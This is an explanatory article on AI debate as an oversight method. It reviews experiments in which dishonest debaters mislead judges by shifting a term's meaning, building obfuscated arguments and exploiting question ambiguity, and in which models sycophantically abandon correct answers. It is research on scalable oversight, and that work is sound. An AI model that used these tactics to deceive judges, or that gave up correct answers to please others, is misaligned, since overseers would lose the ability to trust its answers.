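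*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than any in the earlier studies. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. These figures are not comparable with the much higher ones from New York and London, because the researchers had arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

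The debaters in that experiment also had no hidden text to search or verified quotes to offer. They argued from what the model already knew, and the judge had to decide whether to believe them. An honest debater could still pick a weak argument, but no single passage would have settled the matter. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that strong would still miss the invoice if it had a long story and could quote only a few hundred characters of it.

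## Honest debaters who concede, misread or lie

An honest debater who has quoted the right passage can still lose by saying something false. In two of the 24 New York debates that the false answer won, the honest debater made a false statement and the opponent exposed it. Michael and colleagues used the same tag for deliberate lies and innocent mistakes. They published a transcript of each, but don't say whether these are the two debates they tagged.

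### A lie about a killing

In *Stalemate in Space*, Evelyn poses as a dancer to enter the compound of Perat, an enemy official who can read minds. The question is what Evelyn and Perat's relationship is like. The answer marked correct is that Perat trusts Evelyn because she has fooled him. The false answer is that he manipulates her because he has probed her true consciousness.

The dishonest debater opened with two quotes about Perat's probe of Evelyn's mind. One supported the marked answer, because the probe found "the artificial memories she supplied." The honest debater quoted a passage in which Perat accepts Evelyn at face value because of those false memories. The judge doubted that this amounted to trust and lowered the credence in the marked answer from 50% to 35%.

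In the second round, the dishonest debater claimed that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father, Lord Kane. The quoted passage identifies the killer only as "she". The honest debater began well by supplying the text that followed the opponent's opening quotes, including the remark that "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", but also said that another woman had killed Kane and promised evidence in the next speech. The judge moved to 75% for the marked answer and asked who had really killed him.

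Michael and colleagues don't specify which statement was the lie, but the dishonest debater went on to attack the claim about a second woman, arguing that only Perat and Evelyn were on the balcony when the scene began. The honest debater quoted a line in which "the woman" lifts a weapon, and said that Evelyn was watching her. The judge replied that "the woman" could just as well be Evelyn, and dropped to 33%. The judge also noticed that the dishonest debater had never answered the point about eluding the probe.

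In the last round, the dishonest debater quoted Perat's invitation to Evelyn to join him on the balcony. The honest debater quoted a later mention of a woman prisoner and said she was the killer. The judge objected that this line came after the killing and didn't put a second woman on the balcony. The judge's credence in the marked answer fell to 1%.

The honest debater did not need to lie. It could have agreed that Evelyn fired the gun and asked how that showed Perat had read her real thoughts. The dishonest debater never produced evidence that he had. Instead, the killer's identity became the main issue, and the honest debater was wrong about it. The final round reduced the odds on the marked answer by a factor of about 49, although its new evidence was almost entirely about who was on a balcony.

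The lie might also have worked. If the judge had stopped after the second round, the marked answer would have won at 75% and the debate would have counted as a success. Irving and colleagues had predicted that if only winning matters, a debater who is behind has a reason to take risks, such as lying. They suggested that judges could discourage this by giving graded scores.

The New York debates already used graded scores. Each debater received $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. A debater who accepts a final credence of 35% scores −1.5. Suppose a lie would give equal chances of ending at 75% or 1%. Under those assumptions, lying would raise the chance of winning from zero to a half but lower the average score to −3.5. The scoring rule still didn't deter this debater from lying.

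### A misreading that the judge called a lie

The second transcript comes from a random sample of the New York debates. In *Jupiter's Joke*, a prisoner called Casey Ritter goes to Jupiter's Great Red Spot to trade stolen emeralds for the secret of anti-gravity. The question is what the title means. The answer marked correct is that a court sends Casey to face supposedly deadly scorpion people who turn out to be less dangerous than expected. The false answer is that the scorpions are tricking Casey and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom.

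The honest debater misread the story and said in the opening speech that the emeralds belonged to another prisoner, Pard, and were already on Jupiter. The mistake mattered because the scorpions could hardly plan to steal emeralds from Casey if he hadn't brought any. The honest debater also quoted a line saying that the scorpions aren't ferocious if you leave them alone. The judge called this disingenuous, because the line comes long before Casey meets a scorpion. Credence in the marked answer fell from 50% to 35%.

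The dishonest debater then quoted a passage that places Pard's hidden emeralds on Mars, and accused the honest debater of lying. The honest debater agreed about Mars, admitted reading too quickly, and pointed out that there was still no evidence of a ransom plot. The judge returned to 50%, so the admission did no visible harm at first.

But the judge also asked the honest debater to "reconcile the lie," even though the explanation was already in the speech. The honest debater admitted the mistake again. The judge replied that this was the second time the debater had told "a flat-out lie" and that this alone was enough to decide the vote. The marked answer finished at 10%. The judge may have counted the quote about ferocity as the first lie or counted the same mistake twice.

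The judge also said that neither side had proved there was a joke and that the dishonest debater's explanation seemed more reasonable, so the debate might have gone the same way without the mistake. The honest debater had conceded that the story never really discusses a joke. The dishonest debater had made a more damaging concession, that there was no direct evidence for the plot, but the judge didn't hold it against them.

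Honest debaters also misread stories in debates they win. In a debate about *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, the honest debater described the character Starre as a millionaire's daughter. The opponent's quotes show that she is his granddaughter, but the opponent never used the error. The honest debater also had a verified quote that stated the marked answer almost word for word, and the judge ended the debate 99% confident in that answer. The dishonest debater had accused the honest one of lying in that debate as well, but the judge asked for evidence and got none that helped.

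### Penalising exposed lies

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the verdict then fails to answer the question. Michael and colleagues describe this as a stricter rule, under which judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. The proposal also lets a debater win by refuting one of the opponent's arguments, which keeps debates short.

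The rule works if the honest debater never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that opponents expose a false statement by the honest debater in a share $h$ of debates, and by the dishonest debater in a share $d$. A judge who starts at even odds, and learns only that one particular debater has made such a statement, should give that debater's answer this probability of being false:

$$P=\frac{d}{d+h}.$$

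When $h$ is zero, the probability is 1 and the rule is always right. If $d$ is 20% and $h$ is 5%, the probability is 80%, so if the judge automatically votes against a debater caught lying, the false answer wins one such debate in five. Nobody has measured these rates, but a judge who goes from even odds to 99% because of an exposed lie is assuming that dishonest debaters get caught 99 times as often as honest ones.

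Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule because their honest debaters could misread a story and because judges often couldn't tell whether someone had lied. They also wanted to see what norms would develop. Their judges only had to identify the marked answer, but still tended to turn strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie. Under the relaxed instructions, the judges of *Stalemate in Space* and *Jupiter's Joke* therefore imposed much of the penalty themselves, and the honest debaters lost.

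The researchers expect that penalising exposed lies will become more useful as debaters improve. Better debaters should misread less, which lowers $h$. But $d$ may fall too, because a skilled dishonest debater can avoid statements that a quote would disprove and build a case from selected true ones. An exposed falsehood becomes better evidence against a debater only if honest mistakes decline faster than detectable lies. The New York study doesn't test whether they do.

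The rule could still be worthwhile in training even if it sometimes produces the wrong verdict. Over many debates, it gives both sides a reason to avoid false statements and leaves the dishonest side with fewer ways to defend its answer. These benefits don't help someone who needs the right answer to a single question.

To make honest mistakes less damaging, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. The honest debater in *Jupiter's Joke* wrote in capitals that the emeralds were already on Jupiter, and a more cautious claim would have left less to retract. Another suggestion is to use a different agent for each step, so that nobody has to defend a predecessor's lie or mistake. The judge would then have to assess individual statements, which may be harder than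 judging the whole debate.

A judge could also ignore the debater's conduct and consider only the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from AI models, takes this approach in a protocol with a single advocate. The prompt instructs the judge to decide only whether the advocate's original solution is correct, so later mistakes or corrections should not affect the verdict. However, the judge must be able to assess the solution, which is the original difficulty. The prompt also instructs the judge to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the advocate may have made the result up. A correct answer can therefore still lose because of how the advocate supports it.

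### Giving up a point and giving up the answer

Honest debaters sometimes have to concede something, because the false answer often contains a true statement. In a New York consultancy about *End as a Hero*, the question was why the authorities wouldn't let a man named Granthan return to Earth. The marked answer was that they feared someone was controlling him, and the other option was that he was the only survivor of a disaster. The consultant argued for the marked answer and agreed that Granthan was the only survivor, but said this had nothing to do with the decision. The judge's confidence in the marked answer rose from 50% to 80% and then to 99%. There was no opponent to exploit the concession, but the consultant's argument would probably have held up against one, because the concession didn't weaken the explanation for the authorities' decision.

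Whether a concession is safe depends on the question. Another consultancy was about convicts who let doctors alter their bodies for work on other planets, and the question was what the primary benefit of the change was. The consultant, who was defending the false answer, conceded that efficient labour and shorter prison sentences were benefits but argued that they were secondary to gaining superpowers. This left only the word "primary" to argue about. The judge thought the discussion was turning into semantics and ended up giving the marked answer a 90% probability.

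In *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater conceded a point about the emeralds, which removed an objection to the false answer but did not rule out the marked answer. The debater also said that the scorpions were dangerous when provoked. This is consistent with the marked answer, which says only that they are less dangerous than expected, but an already suspicious judge could take it as backing down.

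Under the original proposal, a debater who changes the answer itself should lose. In the holiday debate, Alice loses if she drops Alaska for Hawaii, because Bob's case for Bali was good enough to defeat her first answer. Irving and colleagues admit this rule is unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other. They were describing debaters who already use their best available arguments and so have nothing to correct.

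A later protocol gave debaters a safe way to concede smaller points. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes rounds in which each debater objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can challenge an objection or concede it, which makes it part of that debater's own argument. If any objections are challenged, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

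Under these rules, the honest debater in *Jupiter's Joke* could have ceded the point about Mars and continued. The honest debater in *Stalemate in Space* would have risked the whole debate by insisting on a second woman, because the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. One mistaken challenge could decide the result, so an honest debater has to recognise which objections are right. Ceding is also risky, because if the debaters cede every objection before reaching the limit on rounds, the judge is supposed to assume that those objections were probably valid.

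No honest debater abandons the marked answer in these transcripts, but a dishonest debater gives up in one of the randomly selected New York debates, about *The Princess and the Physicist*. In their second and last speech, the dishonest debater only asked for the judge's vote because it would make them happy. The judge finished at 99% for the marked answer.

### Models that yield to each other

There are few documented cases of a model losing a judged debate because it conceded too much while defending the true answer. Neither the New York nor the London error table has a category for this, so the researchers may have recorded such cases under other tags. The London method probably also made these cases rarer, because it selected arguments for persuasiveness and would seldom have picked a speech that conceded too much.

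Other protocols discourage concessions directly. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a general position that supported its assigned statement. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same view and express it in different words. This drift would mostly weaken the side defending the false statement, but the requirement also stops a model on the true side from conceding.

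More evidence of yielding comes from a different kind of debate, where several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and may change their answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) examines cases in which a model starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one. Telling the models that they would receive a score for correct answers and should maximise it did not appear to reduce the number of these switches. The researchers took the idea from political science, where paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias.

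*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) attributes much of this behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. The models stop disagreeing before they reach the correct conclusion, and the group can end up less accurate than a single model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) traces the behaviour to training on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable answers and discourage dissent. It also distinguishes conformity from two other ways that exchanging messages can worsen models' reasoning, so a model that switches to a wrong answer isn't always giving in to pressure.

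Yielding matters more when models with right answers yield more often than models with wrong ones, which Carro and colleagues found in some conditions. They had panels of model judges discuss a debate and looked at the judges in the minority. In panels without much diversity, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong adopted the correct one. This happened even when the judges who were right had reported greater confidence. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

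All these models were free to change their answers, but a debater with an assigned side can't switch. It could still yield partly, by accepting a false claim that the opponent states confidently or by defending its assigned answer half-heartedly. The group experiments make this plausible, but they don't show how often an honest debater loses because of it.

### Debaters who do not believe their assigned answer

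A model may also argue badly for the marked answer because it favours the other one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether belief affects a debater's success. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

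Every model debated every other, and in the main format each argued both sides of every question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each debate twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, which produced 24 judgments per question. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. The overall ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and below zero for the other two. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Arguing against their beliefs especially lowered the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

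The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the same effect favors the false answer when the honest debater believes it, particularly if the opponent believes it too.

A second test makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments. In each pair, one model had argued both sides of a question. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that it cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent. So the models were less persuasive when they argued against their beliefs, even though those arguments seemed better to GPT-5.

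The judge's own opinions may explain this. In the main format, it favoured the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgments on average, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters share many moral views, a debater arguing for what it believes will often be defending what the judge already thinks, and could win more often without arguing any better. The study can't show how many false wins this effect causes, because its questions have no correct answers.

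The experiment also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. They often switched to the judge's presumed view, but rarely abandoned their own without the description. Debaters also choose their own answers in the original game, so both could choose a false answer because they expect the judge to prefer it, and nobody would argue for the true one.

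## Questions whose marked answer is ambiguous or wrong

If every answer the dataset offers is false, no debater argues for the truth. If the marked answer is wrong, the debate counts as a false win when the judge rejects that answer, even for good reasons, and as a success when the judge accepts it.

### A debate between two wrong answers

The New York debate about *Rx* is a success of this kind. The Red and Green Doctors' real specialties are medicine and surgery, but the judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and the marked answer, "Unknown". The debater assigned "Blood, Brain" quoted the line that gives the real specialties, then discussed what the question writer had probably thought. The Red Doctor handles blood chemistry and looks for a vein in a patient's arm, so a careless reader might conclude that his specialty is blood. The debater admitted that the evidence for brains was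 thinner.

In an opening statement written at the same time as its opponent's, the debater assigned "Unknown" claimed that the doctors split their tasks equally and that nothing connected the Green Doctor with brains. The judge stayed at 50% and asked for another round. The "Blood, Brain" debater then quoted the Green Doctor telling his colleague, "This is a medical case and it's all yours," which contradicts the claim of an equal split. The "Unknown" debater replied that this case was different because the Green Doctor was afraid of killing the king. The judge, "deeply confused," reasoned that if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, "Unknown" could win by default, and finished at 60% for "Unknown".

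That reasoning does not account for the fact that the quoted line refutes both answers. The "Blood, Brain" debater also seems to have lost partly by being candid, since the judge rejected the answer for a reason that debater had supplied. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the debater who told the judge the real answer scored −1.3 and the opponent −0.7.

The debater labeled honest in this debate made a false claim, and the debater labeled dishonest exposed it. Under the stricter rule in the original proposal, which penalises exposed lies, the judge should have voted against "Unknown", and that vote would have counted as an error in the accuracy figures. So a judge who rewards truthful debaters can appear less accurate when the marked answer is wrong.

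The 84% accuracy in New York is therefore how often judges picked the option that the dataset marks as correct. That option is usually the true one, but in *Rx* the judge had no true option to pick. In the original game, debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could have answered "medicine and surgery".

### How a wrong answer comes to be marked as correct

Each marked answer is the option that received more than half of the votes, including the question writer's own. According to *QuALITY* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, the other voters had unlimited time to read the story. The team dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers did not consider answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

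To check the result, the team gave 367 of the questions to new readers, with three readers per question. The majority agreed with the marked answer on 93.5% of the questions. Agreement was 97.0% on the easy questions and 89.1% on the hard ones, which most people get wrong when they have little time to read. Yet the new readers rated 98.5% of the questions as answerable and unambiguous. Some of the disagreement must come from readers' mistakes, but people evidently disagree with the marked answer more often than they notice a problem with the question.

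The New York debates used only hard questions, which probably selected for faulty ones too, because someone skimming a story has little reason to pick an answer that the story contradicts. Michael and colleagues tried to limit this problem by requiring that every reader with unlimited time had chosen the marked answer. But 59% of their questions had only three such readers, and the rest had five. The *Rx* question evidently passed this test, so all of these readers must have chosen "Unknown", perhaps because none of the four options was true. Readers may all choose the same option because they think the writer intended it, even if it is wrong.

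### Bad questions, fine distinctions and unstated answers

Six of the tags on New York's 24 lost debates concern the question. Three are for bad questions, which assume something false or have a plainly wrong marked answer. Two are for slight differences in meaning, and one is for an answer that the text only implies. A debate can have several tags, so these six cover between three and six debates.

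Michael and colleagues count only bad questions as errors in the data, and list the other two under "subtle errors". With subtle errors, a skilled honest debater can explain why a small difference in wording matters, or combine several clues to argue for something the story never states. But if the marked answer is false, arguing more skillfully won't make it true, and a judge who reasons well about the story may be more likely to reject it.

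None of the published transcripts is identified as one of the six cases. A similar dispute over wording arose in the consultancy about convicts with altered bodies, where the answer depended on the word "primary". Before reading any arguments, the judge considered the question writer and gave the marked answer 55%, partly because it seemed too clever to have been invented as a distractor.

### How many errors faulty questions could explain

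Michael and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy that judges could expect to reach with these questions. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated the marked answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), with 3 meaning that both answers were equally defensible. The researchers assumed that a judge would pick the marked answer half the time when its rating was 3, and never when its rating was 1 or 2. With the rounded percentages they report, that gives

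$$1-\tfrac12(0.10)-0.01-0.02=0.92.$$

Their own figure is about 92.5%, presumably because they used unrounded percentages.

This ceiling can be compared with the error tags. The next table applies the percentages to the 154 human debates.

| Rating of the marked answer | Share of ratings | Debates, roughly | Losses that the ceiling assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (equally defensible) | 10% | 15 | 8 |
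| 2 | 1% | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 (wrong) | 2% | 3 | 3 |
| All doubtful answers | 13% | 20 | 12 |

Of the 24 debates that judges lost, the researchers tagged only three as having bad questions, and at most six as having any problem with the question. An accuracy ceiling of 92.5% would allow faulty questions to explain more of the errors, nearly half.

Their explanation is that debaters may have guessed the intended answer even when they thought it was wrong, in which case the true ceiling is higher than 92.5%. They give *Rx* as an example. Everyone in the experiment knew the judge was looking for the answer the writer had marked. Debaters could therefore argue about what the writer had probably misread, as the "Blood, Brain" debater did, and a judge could often identify the marked answer without believing it.

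The two figures may also differ because of how the researchers obtained them. Some ratings come from debaters who had just spent several rounds attacking the marked answer, which could have made them rate it more harshly. The taggers may have missed faulty questions in some lost debates. The best judges' results are weak evidence for a higher ceiling. The top two judges got all 36 of their debates right. With a ceiling of 92.5%, even a judge who never erred on a sound question would get 36 out of 36 only about 6% of the time. But these two are the best of a larger group, so some of their success may be luck.

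If the tags are roughly complete, faulty questions account for few of the false wins in the New York debates. Leaving out all six errors that a faulty question might explain would raise accuracy from 84% to about 88%. But judges would also have been counted as correct in around 14 of the 20 debates where the marked answer was doubtful. In those 14, the judge may have predicted which answer the question writer marked without finding the truth.

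### Terms that change meaning during a debate

A dishonest debater can also create ambiguity when the question is sound. Barnes and colleagues encountered this in their debates at OpenAI, which used short physics puzzles that confuse a layperson but have one clear answer for someone who understands them. Such puzzles were hard to find. When the team tried to write the dishonest case for several promising ones, they found a reasonable argument for another answer and realized the questions were underspecified.

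In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters often avoided committing themselves. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. The judges struggled to track which questions each side had answered.

A later rule limited each new round to a single challenged objection, which made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater. Each claim lost the context that had made its meaning clear, and the 250 characters allowed for each argument were often too few to define an unfamiliar concept.

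A debater can argue for a false conclusion *Y* by saying that a claim *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*, when *X* has two meanings. Under one meaning, *X* is true but doesn't imply *Y*, and under the other, it implies *Y* but is false. The debater waits to hear which step the opponent attacks, then chooses the meaning that makes that step correct.

In another of the iceberg debates, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is under water. But that ice fills space the air occupied before, so the water need not rise. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The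 dishonest debater can switch between these meanings, telling an opponent who denies the increase that the phrase meant only the ice, and one who denies the spill that it included the air.

The honest debater can point out that a term's meaning has changed, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The explanation takes up much of the character limit and is hard for a judge to follow. The judge also can't simply vote against anyone who uses ambiguous terms, because honest debaters inevitably use them too.

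### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from changing their meaning. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the point when the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adapt its answer to the later attack. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask around ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

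In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy says the word covers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy gives conflicting answers, the honest debater shows them to the judge.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but 5 is counted twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong because only 7 is left. The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means before choosing which part to challenge.

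*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a statement is true or false. In the theoretical version of debate, cross-examination extends what a weak judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, because it handles computations with intermediate states too long to write out. Without it, a dishonest debater, who can only describe the halfway state vaguely, can decide what the description meant after hearing which half the opponent challenges. Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent, with its memory of the debate erased, for a single digit of that state. The copy has no information about which half is in dispute, so its consistent answers work like a complete written record.

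Formal models avoid ambiguity by restricting what the debaters can claim. In a model that Holland and colleagues analyze, one debater states a probability for the next bit of a computation, and the other accepts or disputes it. Disputes go straight to the judge. Because each claim is a number, neither debater can reinterpret its wording. Arguments in ordinary language aren't made of such simple claims, so even with cross-examination, someone has to find a question that settles the meaning.

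Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest debater might get around cross-examination by being evasive and inconsistent. A copy of the debater might reply that the question is badly framed and refuse to choose. The honest debater could show the judge this refusal, but the judge would still have to decide whether it was reasonable. They also suspected that the game has no stable best strategy, because debaters benefit from giving answers that their own copies can predict and their opponents cannot. Cross-examination also does not remove obfuscated arguments, where neither debater knows what to ask because neither can locate the error.

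The procedure is also awkward to test with people, because no one can copy a human debater. The researchers suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers from notes. They had not tried this when they published.

Cross-examination, which lets debaters question each other about what they meant, would not have helped with *Rx*. The "Blood, Brain" debater was clear from the start. The problem lay in the answer options, and the person who wrote the question was not there to explain them.

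### Judging which answer is better

Some statements are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. In the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, the OpenAI team therefore asked the judge to decide whether a claim together with an objection was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Under later rules, the judge compared the two debaters' answers to each sub-question. A judge can then prefer "France has no king" without ruling on whether the original sentence is false.

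This would help with *Rx* if the debaters could propose their own answers, because "medicine and surgery" is better than either option. With the options fixed, the judge still needs some standard for comparing two false answers. "Blood, Brain" might be a better guess about what the doctors do, but "Unknown" might be better for someone who wants to avoid acting on a false detail.

A judge who compares answers one at a time can also miss a misleading framework. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often divided a problem in the wrong way and then made true claims within that division. A judge could correctly prefer each of those claims and still reach the wrong conclusion. The team later let debaters argue about what a round's claims implied together, but this brings back some of the broad comparison the rules were meant to avoid.

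### Deployment without an answer key

When someone uses a debate system to answer a real question, there may be no marked answer and no question writer whose intention the debaters can guess. The New York judges' skill at predicting the writer would then be useless. According to Michael and colleagues, the meaning of an ambiguous question would have to come from the person asking it, including their situation, values and reasons for asking. In the original holiday example, the better destination depends on whether the judge's passport will arrive in time.

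Debaters could get this information from a user profile, infer it from what the judge writes, or ask. Michael and colleagues suggest that the protocol might have to let them ask before they commit to an answer. The OpenAI team eventually had a separate person, who saw neither the debate nor the answer, explain what its physics questions meant. In deployment, the person who knows what the question means will often be the judge, who reads the arguments and can be influenced by them.

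Instead of changing the meaning of a term in an argument, a dishonest debater can persuade the judge to interpret an ambiguous question differently. Michael and colleagues warn that this could lead judges to answers that go against their interests. In the debates about common misconceptions, some dishonest debaters have already won in a similar way, by interpreting an ambiguous question in their favour.

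There is little evidence about how often this would happen on questions without a clear answer. Carro and colleagues note that debate experiments mostly use questions with an identifiable true answer, because otherwise researchers can't measure the judge's accuracy. The subjects on which people hold the strongest views, such as divisive political issues, often have no such answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used mathematical problems, warns that tasks involving value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently. On such tasks, two people who interpret the question differently could read the same debate and disagree about whether the false answer won.

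## False arguments that take longer to refute than the debate allows

Even when the question is clear and the answer marked correct is true, the honest debater may run out of space, because a false claim can fit into one sentence while its refutation needs a long passage, or even the whole story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about an alien ship with human passengers. The correct answer is that the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The false answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending it quotes the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, then adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

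The opposing writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no single quote can prove that. With New York's limits of 750 characters per turn and 250 for quotes, a debater would need 111 turns to quote an average story of 27,700 characters. In a debate of average length, 2.7 rounds, one debater can show the judge only

$$\frac{2.7\times 250}{27{,}700}\approx 2.4\%$$

of the story. That leaves about 1,350 characters, or some 230 words, to explain the quotes, rebut the opponent and answer the judge. The judge can extend the debate at a cost of 0.05 points per round, though some judges stop sooner than they should.

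A good debater can sometimes find a shorter refutation. In the alien ship example, the opposing writer quoted a line in which the masters merely want to question and examine the passengers. This doesn't prove there are no bounty hunters, but it gives the judge a better explanation of who the masters are. Lack of space hurts the honest debater most when the story has no such line.

Extra rounds help only if the dishonest debater doesn't use them to make new claims. Suppose each false claim takes 100 characters to make and 500 to refute. In a 750-character turn, the dishonest debater can make seven claims and the honest debater can refute one. The honest debater must then convince the judge that the other six don't matter.

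### Debates with only one or two turns

The shortest debates have no rebuttals. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to defend correct and incorrect answers to questions about long stories. Each writer wrote one argument of up to 500 characters, independently of the argument for the other answer, and chose one to three snippets from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the material. Unlike the judges in New York and London, they could also open the full story.

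Judges given only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the team chose the false answer. Adding the snippets raised this to 72% to 74%. When judges also had the arguments, accuracy was 68% to 72%, so the arguments gave no clear benefit.

The two-turn experiment added a counter-argument to each argument. Its judges were the 16 who had done best in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. The scoring rewarded abstaining only when a judge was less than 60% sure in one condition, and less than 75% sure in the other. The table gives the judges' final decisions, made after the second round.

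| Material shown with the story | Abstain if less sure than | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Reading the counter-arguments made no statistically significant difference to the judges' accuracy. With the lower threshold, judges decided correctly 72.8% of the time before reading them and 72.2% after. With the higher threshold, accuracy rose by about four points, but it rose almost as much for judges who saw only the new snippets.

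After the one-turn experiment, the researchers had suggested that debate might need rebuttals to work. In the second experiment, a single rebuttal wasn't enough, at least under these conditions. Michael and colleagues offer other explanations for the failure. A writer who never has to defend a claim against criticism has less reason to avoid false ones, and the judges couldn't ask questions. The judges could also skim the story, so they may have paid little attention to what the debaters wrote.

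The London results make skimming the most plausible of these explanations. In London's static debates, judges couldn't ask questions and nobody could answer the final speeches, yet human judges still did much better than people who saw only the question and answers. But the judges couldn't open the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

Judging times in the one-turn experiment also suggest that judges paid little attention to the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with only the snippets and 57 seconds with the snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which few people can read carefully in three extra seconds. In a later survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them. A tight deadline doesn't seem to be the reason, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

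In both experiments, the comparison group already had the snippets that the two sides had selected, so the experiments tested whether the debaters' own words added anything to their evidence. In London, a model judge did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, so the two research groups' findings are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

### More rounds

When Khan and colleagues ran longer debates on 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate a judge as before, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge, became much less accurate after the second round. The researchers infer that the dishonest debater gains more from the extra rounds when the judge is a language model.

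In consultancy, the trend was the opposite. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds because consultants for both answers became less persuasive as the questioning went on, and this mattered more when they were defending the false one. Extra time can therefore help a model judge, but in debate it also gives the dishonest side longer to make its case.

Human judges might make better use of long debates than model judges do. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, seven said that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually made up their minds after the first. The tests with more rounds used only model judges, so they don't show whether more rounds would help people.

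### Errors that neither debater can locate

The debaters described so far know what is wrong with the false answer but lack the space or the quotes to show it. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found a harder case in their physics debates at OpenAI. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could say which step contained the error. The researchers called this an obfuscated argument.

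Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose *N* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *N* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The smaller prime lies in one of these ranges, so exactly one of the claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but can't tell which claim is false without factoring *N*.

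This difficulty didn't arise in the 2018 example about counting primes, where Bob could always tell which half was false. The proofs that a weak judge can settle very hard problems through debate likewise assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can divide the problem in a way that leaves the honest one unable to tell which part is false.

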